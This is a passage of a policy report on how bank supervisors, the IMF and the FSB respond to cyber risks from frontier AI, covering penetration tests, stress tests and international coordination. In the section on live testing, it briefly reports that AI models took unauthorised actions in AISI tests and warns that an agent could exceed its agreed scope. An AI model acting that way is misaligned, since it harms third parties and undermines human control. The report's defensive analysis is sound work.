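Singapore's task force is the newest of the three and has the most practical aims. Its members plan to write guidance on detecting, preventing and responding to sophisticated AI-enabled attacks. Crisanto and colleagues mention no finished guidance, but their paper appeared only weeks after the group began.

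A task force's main advantage is speed. If a bank in Hong Kong notices an intruder trying a new way into its payment gateway and tells the other members at once, they can block the same method within hours, whereas a circular might take weeks to write. This works only if the first bank is willing to admit that it is under attack. A supervisor in the group can encourage such admissions by explaining in advance how it will treat them, but its presence may also make a bank more careful about what it reveals.

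Task forces can also leave people out. Singapore's works through a bank association, so a software supplier would need another way to join. Japan's includes technology firms, which makes more sense for flaws that banks can't fix themselves.

### What each tool can make a bank do

| Tool | Examples | What a bank has to do | What a bank risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Bessent and Powell's meeting, OSFI's email | Nothing specific | Difficulty claiming later that it didn't know |
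| Published expectations | OSFI's bulletins, the Australian letters, the HKMA circular | Be ready to show how it manages the risk | Action under the supervisor's existing rules |
| Examination questions | The American questions in June and October | Answer them truthfully | Formal criticism, then orders or fines |
| Task force | Hong Kong, Singapore, Japan | Nothing, though members agree to cooperate | Missing a useful warning |
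| Voluntary clearing house | Gold Eagle | Nothing | Slower or duplicated repairs |

A private warning is the quickest of these tools, as Bessent and Powell showed on the first day, and it can include details that would be dangerous to publish. But it reaches only its recipients, and outsiders can't check whether the advice was sound. The first American meeting included only the largest banks, which were also the most likely to have Mythos Preview already.

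Anyone can read published expectations, including suppliers and the boards that approve budgets. Examiners can also cite them when a bank claims that its old patching schedule is normal. The authorities in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong and Japan did not need new laws to set these expectations, because each already had powers over the firms it addressed.

The American approach depends much more on individual examiners than the ECB's does. A bank can't refuse to answer them, so a good examiner may learn more about its patching than the ECB will from a written plan. But a bank that hasn't been examined yet doesn't know what answers would be good enough, and two examiners may accept different ones. American regulators could fix this by publishing a short list of what they expect on urgent patches, old systems and suppliers, so that banks could start work before an examination.

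## Testing banks against simulated attacks

Simulated attacks give supervisors better evidence of how quickly a bank would stop an intruder than questioning its staff, who may never have had to do it. In a penetration test, skilled testers try to break into the bank. In a cyber stress test, the supervisor presents a hypothetical attack that has already succeeded, and the bank has to show how it would recover. Journalists often confuse the two. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, for example, calls Britain's penetration tests "stress tests".

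At the bank in the earlier transfer example, penetration testers might take over the forgotten reporting tool and use it to put a one-penny payment into the queue. A stress test might start with 50,000 false payments already in the core banking system and check how the bank would work out what its customers really own. A bank can do well on one test and badly on the other, for example if it is hard to break into but has no clean copy of its accounts.

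### From scoping to a repair plan

British authorities have used a penetration test called CBEST since 2014, sometimes jointly with foreign regulators, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. The test is "intelligence-led", meaning that testers copy the attackers most likely to target the bank being tested. The testers attack the services that matter most to customers and markets, and the people and technology behind them, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024).

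A test begins with scoping, in which a few people at the bank agree with the supervisor on which services to attack and what would count as success, such as creating a payment without sending it. Almost nobody else at the bank knows about the test. An outside intelligence firm then investigates the bank as a criminal would, looking for leaked passwords, exposed servers and employees who reveal too much, and uses what it finds to write attack scenarios.

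Testers then carry out those scenarios on the bank's live systems, while its security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. If the testers get stuck, the people who know about the test can help them, perhaps with an ordinary employee's login, so that they can also test what lies behind the defence that stopped them. Afterwards the testers and the security staff compare their records to see which actions set off an alarm and which went unnoticed. The bank writes a repair plan, and its supervisor follows progress.

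The EU's version, TIBER-EU, works in much the same way. The ECB and national central banks published it in 2018 as a framework that each country could choose to adopt. DORA has since made such tests compulsory for firms that authorities select. Those firms must test their critical functions on live systems at least every three years, though an authority can ask for more or less frequent tests. Detailed rules from 2025 require the attack phase to last at least 12 weeks. The ECB revised TIBER-EU that year to match, so a bank that follows the framework should also meet DORA's testing requirements. The law sets no fixed interval for CBEST tests, which depend on supervisors asking for them.

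The same detailed rules let a bank base one scenario on a threat that doesn't exist yet. A bank could therefore test itself against an attacker using next year's models without a change in the law.

### The same weaknesses again

British regulators published their latest CBEST findings on 21 January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026). American Banker quotes the regulators as saying the findings "continue to highlight gaps in firms' foundational cyber defenses". Testers found badly configured and unpatched machines, weak or carelessly stored passwords, and staff with more access than they needed. Some banks had poorly divided networks or missed signs of an intruder. Employees fell for impersonation, and some help desks didn't check callers properly.

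Attackers don't need a frontier model to exploit these weaknesses, and the findings came out more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They support the view that banks should fix the basics first, but they may understate the danger. Testers who have 12 weeks and find a weak password will use it, so the bank learns little about a difficult flaw in its payment software that would have taken them months. An attacker running many copies of a model could try both the password and the flaw.

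CBEST could also fill a gap in AISI's tests, because a bank's usual security team is at work during a CBEST test. If testers used a frontier model, they would learn whether it could get past a competent team trying to stop it. Results for individual banks would be confidential, but regulators could publish a summary, as they do now.

### The ECB's 2024 stress test

The ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, which predates Mythos, covered 109 banks. In the scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Banks had to show how they would activate their crisis plans, work out which services the attack affected, contact customers and the police, and keep operating by other means. They also had to explain how they would restore their data from backups and coordinate with suppliers.

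All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and sent in documents. The ECB also asked 28 of them to carry out a real recovery test, and supervisors visited those banks to check the results. For the other 81, the exercise mostly tested what they had written down. This can expose a clear failure, such as a plan that names no one to restore the accounts, but it may not reveal that a recovery described as taking six hours would actually take three days.

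The ECB reported in July 2024 that banks had response and recovery frameworks. But some needed to plan for a wider range of attacks, make sure they could meet their own recovery targets, and better estimate their losses and their dependence on outside technology companies. The test had no pass mark and did not directly change how much capital a bank had to hold. Supervisors gave each bank its own findings to address.

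The exercise also had each bank recover from its own incident, so a plan to call in the supplier's engineers would have looked reasonable even if dozens of other banks planned to call the same ones.

### What the Bank of England plans for 2027

The Bank of England plans to include frontier AI in its next Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, in 2027. It confirmed this in the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore services, and how the disruption could affect financial stability.

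In a separate exercise scheduled for December 2026, the authorities will practise coordinating their response to several simultaneous incidents, all involving frontier AI. This is worth rehearsing separately because banks can't make some of the decisions involved, such as whether to keep a national payment system open late while two of its largest users are offline. In October CMORG simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do.

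The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) is the best guide to what the 2027 scenario might contain. It describes three possible futures. In the best one, defenders repair flaws as fast as attackers find them, but constant patching strains banks and sometimes causes outages. In the middle one, large banks adapt well, but problems still spread through smaller shared suppliers, common software, or sectors such as telecoms. In the worst one, attackers quickly get much better models, known flaws pile up, and criminals exploit the same weakness at several firms at once.

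The middle future would probably make the most useful test. A bank can't learn much from the best future, because it could handle that one with more staff. The worst might defeat every bank, which wouldn't show which had prepared better. The middle one also includes a case banks could easily overlook, in which a supplier shuts down a healthy service as a precaution and cuts off all its customers.

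Three assumptions in the 2024 style of test need to change. The simulated attacker should move faster, to expose banks that would respond too late because they wait for a morning meeting. The test should simulate trouble at several banks at once. It should also assume that suppliers run out of staff, since the Bank warned in July that they "may be unable to support all affected clients at the same time". The Bank also wrote that future tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to the shorter time available for recovery.

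When a cyberattack disrupts a bank, its customers can't always switch to another. After its 2024 cyber stress test, the Bank of England found that large payments between institutions might not be "substitutable or portable" because the services are complex and made to order, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025). A scenario that lets a bank's corporate customers switch temporarily to a rival would therefore understate the disruption.

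The July report also raises the question of whether banks need stronger means of recovery. One option is a "bare metal rebuild", in which engineers reinstall everything on empty machines in an isolated environment because they no longer trust any of the old software. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service in the meantime. Both are expensive, and the 2027 test could show which banks need them. The British authorities' consultation on cyber guidance, open until 26 February 2027, proposes no additional rules, so a stricter recovery standard would need a further decision.

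The industry seems to accept that the threat is changing. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of the firms that replied expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Since July the Bank has run a forum where firms with access to advanced models share information with the authorities and the NCSC. These firms could help keep the scenario realistic.

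The Bank of England may also focus on AI in its next system-wide exploratory scenario, which tests how shocks travel through financial markets, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). A source said the Bank had not yet decided. The concerns include trading agents that all sell at once.

### Illustration: a two-day scenario

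This invented scenario again involves the 20 banks that share one batch-payment program. Unlike the ECB's 2024 test, it has pass criteria. Hour 0 is 8 a.m. on a Thursday, and salaries are due by 5 p.m. on Friday, hour 33. The bank has decided in advance that it can tolerate four hours without card payments and 22 hours without its full accounts.

| Hour | What the bank learns | What it has to do | It passes if |
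|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attackers are sending false payments through an unknown flaw | Cut the program off from the core | It does so within 30 minutes |
| 2 | The attackers have also changed account balances | Take the core offline and start a card service with low spending limits | Cards work again by hour 6 |
| 8 | The supplier has a patch, but the bank is in the last group to get help | Choose another way to pay salaries | A named manager decides by hour 10 |
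| 12 | The last clean copy of the accounts dates from 2 a.m. on Thursday | Restore it and add the genuine payments made since | By hour 24, every account is either correct or frozen for checking |
| 33 | Salaries are due | Repeat last month's salaries through the ordinary payment service and correct them later | 99% of employees have been paid |
| 38 | The supplier's engineers have finished | Test the patched program and reconnect it | It rejects the dangerous file and accepts a month of old ones |

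The supplier has four teams of engineers, and each team needs six hours per bank. If attackers had hit only this bank, a team would have finished at hour 14, well before salaries were due. With 20 banks in the queue, the teams finish four banks every six hours from hour 14 to hour 38, and the last four get their program back too late. No bank knows beforehand whether it will be one of those four, so all 20 need another way to pay salaries.

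A fifth team would bring the last banks back at hour 32, an hour before the deadline. A supervisor running this exercise should therefore include the supplier and ask how many clients it could help at once. DORA offers a partial model, since it allows several financial firms to share a penetration test of a common supplier.

The supervisor could then run the exercise again with a faster attacker. If the false payments did serious damage within five minutes, a bank that needed 30 minutes to disconnect the program would fail, however good its staff were. It would need a system that blocks suspicious payments automatically. If the scenario specified the attacker's speed instead of naming a model, the exercise would not go out of date as soon as a better model appeared.

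### Three years is a long time

DORA's usual three-year interval between tests made more sense when attackers' abilities changed slowly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold in three years. This is an extrapolation rather than a forecast, but the same trend implies almost a fourfold increase even over nine months, a plausible time for one full test from scoping to repair plan.

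Banks can't realistically run full tests every few months, because the tests take up the same specialists who repair flaws. A bank could instead keep a copy of the systems covered by its last test and use each important new model to attack it. These attacks are cheap to run, but building a faithful copy costs much more, and testing on a copy can't fully replace a live test.

### Live systems and the testers' own models

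CBEST examines security in "live" corporate environments, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *2024 CBEST thematic findings* (2024). This is the test's great strength, because it can find real weaknesses such as an old reporting tool or a careless help desk, but it is also dangerous. A human tester who gets into the core banking system knows to stop before posting thousands of payments, but an AI agent might not. Models have already taken unauthorised actions in AISI's tests. An agent that went outside the agreed scope could also reach the systems of a supplier or another bank that had not consented to the test.

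Testers can reduce the risk by requiring a person to approve every action that could change a live system. But waiting for approval makes the simulated attacker slower than a real one, so the bank may overestimate how much time it has to respond. It seems better to measure speed on a copy of the system, where the agent can act without approval, and use the live test to find out which routes an attacker could use.

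AI companies partly determine whether testers have models as strong as the attackers'. DORA requires the euro area's largest banks to hire outside testers. Yet OpenAI's internal-use rule appears to exclude testing firms that attack a client's network, and Anthropic requires separate approval for such work. Testers can always use open-weight models, but none is as strong as the Astra models.

A test with a weaker model can still expose flaws, but a bank that stops such an attack shouldn't conclude that it could stop a better-equipped attacker. The bank's supervisor should at least record which model the testers used and what its safeguards blocked. AI companies could help by approving testing firms to use stronger models for the duration of a particular CBEST or TIBER-EU test. These applications would be among the easier ones to check, because the supervisor already knows who the testers are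 and what they may attack.

### Hong Kong's new framework

The HKMA can take these problems into account from the start because it is still developing its new testing framework with the industry. Hong Kong already has an intelligence-led penetration test, iCAST, which the HKMA introduced in 2016 for banks with higher cyber risk. The new framework may put more weight on recovery, because the HKMA has recognised that successful breaches may become more likely, as Crisanto and colleagues explain.

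The HKMA's task force on AI-driven cyber risks could help arrange joint exercises. If the new framework covers only one bank at a time, it will probably not reveal the delays that occur when several banks need the same supplier's engineers at once. A sensible first step would be for several banks that share a supplier to restore their services on the same day.

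## What the IMF and other international bodies have done

A company that supplies software to banks in Hong Kong may also supply banks in 30 other countries, and no supervisor can make all those banks take part in a joint exercise. International bodies can help because they regularly bring together officials from many countries. In 2026 they published warnings, analysis and promises about frontier AI. None of this required banks to do anything new, mainly because these bodies have no direct power over banks.

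### The IMF's work from 2024 to June 2026

The IMF treated cyberattacks as a threat to financial stability well before Mythos Preview, and its April 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* had a chapter on them. IMF staff found that extreme losses from cyber incidents had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, and that smaller American banks tended to lose some deposits after an attack. No incident had yet caused a systemic crisis.

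On 12 April 2026, five days after Anthropic's announcement, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, warned on CBS News that the global monetary system was not ready for AI cyber threats. Finance ministers and central bankers were about to gather in Washington for the IMF's spring meetings.

In a blog post on 7 May, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), the IMF wrote that extreme losses from an attack could leave banks short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency. It said defences "will inevitably be breached", so authorities should give as much attention to containing attacks and recovering from them as to preventing them.

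The post also said that limited access to models with advanced hacking skills was reducing the danger, as was the use of closed, specialised financial software, which was harder to attack than open-source software. The IMF expected both protections to weaken quickly. It was right about access, since anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but there is much less evidence on whether closed software has become easier to attack.

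At the end of June, Tobias Adrian and colleagues published their longer staff note. According to its disclaimer, the note gives its authors' views, which aren't necessarily those of the IMF, its board or its management. Its proposals are therefore not strictly IMF policy, although Adrian, the lead author, has repeated several of them on the IMF's blog.

The note mainly warns that AI will let attackers exploit one flaw in shared software at many banks before the banks can fix it. It calls for governments to intervene because no single bank has enough reason to pay for preventing this. It also recommends that banks limit how far an intruder can get, practise recovery, and use automated defences that react as fast as automated attacks.

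Adrian and colleagues identify five structural weaknesses:

- AI's hacking skills are useful to attackers as well as defenders, and the models need less and less human help.
- Banks depend on the same software and on a small number of cloud and AI companies.
- Supervisors have gaps in their oversight of suppliers, operational resilience and AI-related cyber risks.
- Poorer countries have less access to advanced defences.
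- Models are improving faster than the tests and institutions that are supposed to keep them safe.

Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises, illustrates the last weakness. Mythos Preview scored 100% on it, so supervisors can no longer learn much about new models from Cybench results. The paper also warns supervisors against relying too heavily on certificates that AI companies provide about their own products.

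The note proposes seven actions for national authorities. The last column of the table gives a measure that resembles each one.

| Action | What authorities should do | A similar measure |
|---|---|---|
| Update surveillance | Include AI-driven attacks on shared technology when monitoring financial stability | The ESRB's quarterly reassessments |
| Oversee suppliers | Learn which cloud and AI companies many banks need, and whether banks could replace them | The EU's list of 19 critical suppliers |
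| Coordinate across sectors | Prepare jointly with energy, telecoms and other industries | Gold Eagle |
| Expand exercises | Test recovery together with the effects on banks' cash and on markets | The Bank of England's 2027 stress test |
| Improve disclosure | Require prompt incident reports in a standard form | Incident reporting under DORA |
| Coordinate internationally | Promote thorough, comparable safety tests of AI models | Andrew Bailey's call for testing before release |
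| Build monitoring capacity | Check that banks and supervisors have enough money and specialists | BaFin's new division for short IT inspections |

Several of these measures are older than the note, so its proposals are mostly a sensible summary of what the more active authorities were already doing. Two of the headings also suggest broader measures than the text beneath them describes. The action on "AI-specific" disclosure is about banks reporting incidents, and the one on monitoring frontier AI is mostly about budgets and staff. Neither would require an AI company to tell supervisors what its next model can do. The note comes closest to this under international coordination, where it calls for common approaches to disclosure and basic safeguards.

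### What the IMF can do

*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, July 2026) lists surveillance, financial-sector assessments and capacity development as the ways the IMF helps countries. Surveillance is a regular, usually annual, review of a country's economy. In a financial-sector assessment, a team of specialists spends much longer examining the country's banks, markets and supervisors. Capacity development is training and technical advice, such as teaching a central bank's staff how to inspect a bank's software patching.

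Cybersecurity is already part of the IMF's financial-sector assessments. A team might find, for example, that a central bank would need five days to restore its payment system, and recommend that the bank build a protected backup. The government can accept, postpone or ignore the advice. The IMF can't order a bank to install a patch or an AI company to delay a model.

These assessments are also infrequent. The IMF requires them every five years for 32 countries and territories with important financial sectors and every ten years for another 15. They are voluntary for all others. A country on the five-year schedule that had its assessment in early 2026, just before Mythos Preview, might not have another until 2031. Annual reviews can fill some of the gap, but they have to cover the whole economy.

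The IMF's ability to bring officials together may be more useful at this speed. Its meetings gather finance ministers and central bank governors twice a year from almost every country. A minister who controls a budget can pay for more supervisors, which a bank's head of security can't do.

### The gap facing poorer countries

A bank in a poorer country often runs the same operating systems and cloud services as a bank in London, so it has many of the same flaws. But it usually has fewer people to deal with them, and its supervisor has fewer specialists to check the work. Adrian and colleagues add that such banks rely more on small suppliers for specialised financial software, and that these suppliers can be slow to write patches.

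A bank with too few engineers stays exposed longer after each patch comes out. If the flaw is in a small supplier's program, the bank also has to wait for the supplier to write the patch, and hiring more of its own engineers won't shorten that wait.

In a May post, the IMF warned that attackers may seek out regions with weaker defences. Two past attacks on central banks show the possible consequences, though neither involved frontier AI. In 2016 thieves broke into Bangladesh's central bank, used its Swift connection to request almost $1 billion from its account in New York, and stole $81 million. A police investigator said the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network switches that cost $10 each. In December 2023 an attack on the Central Bank of Lesotho disrupted the national payment system and stopped transactions between the country's banks.

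The IMF surveyed central banks and supervisors for its 2024 chapter and found that only about half of the countries had either a cybersecurity strategy for the financial sector or dedicated regulations.

It is much harder to establish what central banks in poorer countries have done since April 2026. Crisanto and colleagues list official responses from the EU and ten countries and territories, of which only South Africa is an emerging economy. The South African Reserve Bank wrote to the industry about frontier AI, setting out the need for continuous monitoring and the responsibilities of boards and senior managers. Central banks missing from the list may have sent private warnings, as Canada's supervisor did in April.

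Access to the models was unequal at first. Crisanto and colleagues name 14 of the countries that Project Glasswing reached in June, and India is the only emerging economy among them. Since then, Anthropic has opened applications to organisations in every country it serves, and open-weight models have improved. But a large scan with Mythos 5.2 costs about 10,000 dollars, which could be a year's pay for a software engineer in some countries. A bank then also needs people who can check the results.

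Giving these banks a model is therefore only part of a solution. Aldasoro and colleagues cite research in which firms were best protected against cyber risk when they combined AI tools with their own AI development, which a bank with two security employees can't realistically do.

Adrian and colleagues think poorer countries get some protection from custom-made programs, because AI is less effective against such programs. Banks would be unwise to rely on this, though, because these programs also take the longest to patch.

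Their most practical suggestion is to use scarce computing power on the suppliers behind payment systems and other shared infrastructure. If a small company provides payment software to ten countries, a thorough search of its code for flaws would help all ten, and the IMF or a richer central bank could lend specialists to check the findings. The supplier would still have to write the patches, so some of the help should go to its programmers.

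### The G7's promises and the Financial Stability Board's letter

On 19 May, according to Aldasoro and colleagues, the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, made several commitments. They agreed to share more information, identify best practices, strengthen the financial sector's preparedness and map the cyber risks that AI models create. A shared map could be valuable if it showed which suppliers several countries depend on. But there is little public evidence of what these commitments have achieved, and the G7 includes none of the countries with the weakest defences.

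The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China, India and Brazil, and is in regular contact with about 70 others. Its chair is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. On 31 August the FSB published his letter to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, who were meeting in Asheville, North Carolina.

Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. He also asked them to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. The Bank of England had raised that option in July.

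National supervisors had already asked banks for most of this, but Bailey's request to governments was more unusual. He wanted them to take "appropriate steps" to support the safe release and deployment of models, and to treat this as a priority, according to the FSB's press release (2026). Bailey wrote that many countries had no systems for managing the deployment of advanced models, Seers reported for Reuters. He was writing to ministers, who were a better audience for this request than banks because they can propose laws and pay for testing. But the phrase "appropriate steps" lets each government decide what to do, if anything.

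The FSB said it was looking at what it could do within its mandate. Its decisions are not binding, as its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains, but it can influence its members by having them review one another's rules and by offering common tools. In 2025, it published a standard format for reporting cyber incidents, which could save a bank operating in several countries from having to describe the same attack differently in each one.

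The FSB's main AI publication of 2026 is a set of 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI, completed in October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the set as a framework for strengthening governance. When the FSB consulted on the practices in June, it said they were neither an international standard nor designed for the risks of frontier models, according to Orrick (2026). Some would still help. For instance, a bank that keeps a good list of its AI suppliers will learn sooner that an attack on one of them affects it.

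Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October, before its ministers met in Bangkok. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that he mentioned AI among the risks to the financial system and called for continued vigilance. The FSB expects the safe adoption of AI to remain an important part of its work in 2027.

### Do banks need new rules?

Crisanto and colleagues work at the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports supervisors around the world. After comparing official responses, they concluded in September that authorities were using their existing rules and asking banks to act faster, rather than creating special cyber rules for frontier AI.

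The international guidance behind those rules predates frontier AI. The guidance for payment and settlement systems dates from 2016, the FSB's practices for recovering from cyber incidents from 2020, and the Basel Committee's principles for operational resilience from 2021. Crisanto and colleagues consider this a solid foundation and propose additions, mainly for AI agents that act on their own. They say a bank should keep a list of its agents and a log of what they do, limit what they can access, require a person to approve high-impact actions, and have a reliable way to stop the agents.

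The survey records what authorities have said and done, so it can't show whether banks now patch their software faster. Officials from the jurisdictions it covers also commented on a draft, and they had little reason to object to the conclusion that their existing rules were adequate.

Even so, the conclusion seems mostly right for banks, since British penetration tests keep finding weaknesses that existing rules require banks to fix. Those rules do much less about software makers that are slow to write patches, a problem that needs legislation outside banking, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

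Adrian and colleagues identify a different gap, writing that governance of frontier AI "remains largely voluntary and developer-led". This is compatible with Crisanto and colleagues' conclusion, because a bank supervisor could apply every existing rule and still have no say in whether a company releases a model that makes attacks easier.

The events of 2026 largely support Adrian and colleagues, because in April Anthropic and OpenAI each decided for themselves how widely to release their models. The EU's AI Act is an exception, as it requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The American order of 12 June is another, but it came only after Anthropic had released the models. An agreed pre-release procedure might have revealed the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards without cutting off anyone's access.

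### Testing models before release

In a speech on 14 July, Bailey called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before their release. If several countries' institutes agreed on common tests, they could divide the work and warn supervisors about what a new model could do. Banks could then bring forward urgent repairs. Countries without an institute would probably benefit most, if they received the results.

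AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and Crisanto and colleagues report that the European Commission plans to set up its own capacity to evaluate models in 2027. But these tests will not protect banks from models whose developers refuse to take part, and an open-weight model can't be recalled if a serious problem appears after release. Testing also doesn't settle who may delay a release, or for how long. A long delay could keep a better defensive tool from banks while criminals used other models.

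In his July blog post, Adrian also warns governments against policies that favour a small set of approved AI providers, because banks would then depend even more on the same few companies. If only the largest developers could afford the tests, testing might reduce the danger from new models but increase concentration risk. Public institutes could avoid much of this problem by paying for the tests.

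The best case for Bailey's proposal is that even a few weeks' warning would help a bank decide which systems to patch or isolate first. That benefit doesn't depend on a power to block models. Adrian and colleagues also argue that governments can't rely on containing the models, because other developers will gain the same abilities.

The G20 is a better place than the G7 to negotiate joint testing because it includes China, where many of the best open-weight models come from. But the United States held the G20 presidency in 2026, and President Trump's June executive order favoured voluntary cooperation with AI companies over compulsory approval before release. Britain, which already has AISI, holds the presidency in 2027 and can put joint testing on the agenda. The tests would cover most of the strongest models only if the American and Chinese governments both supported them.
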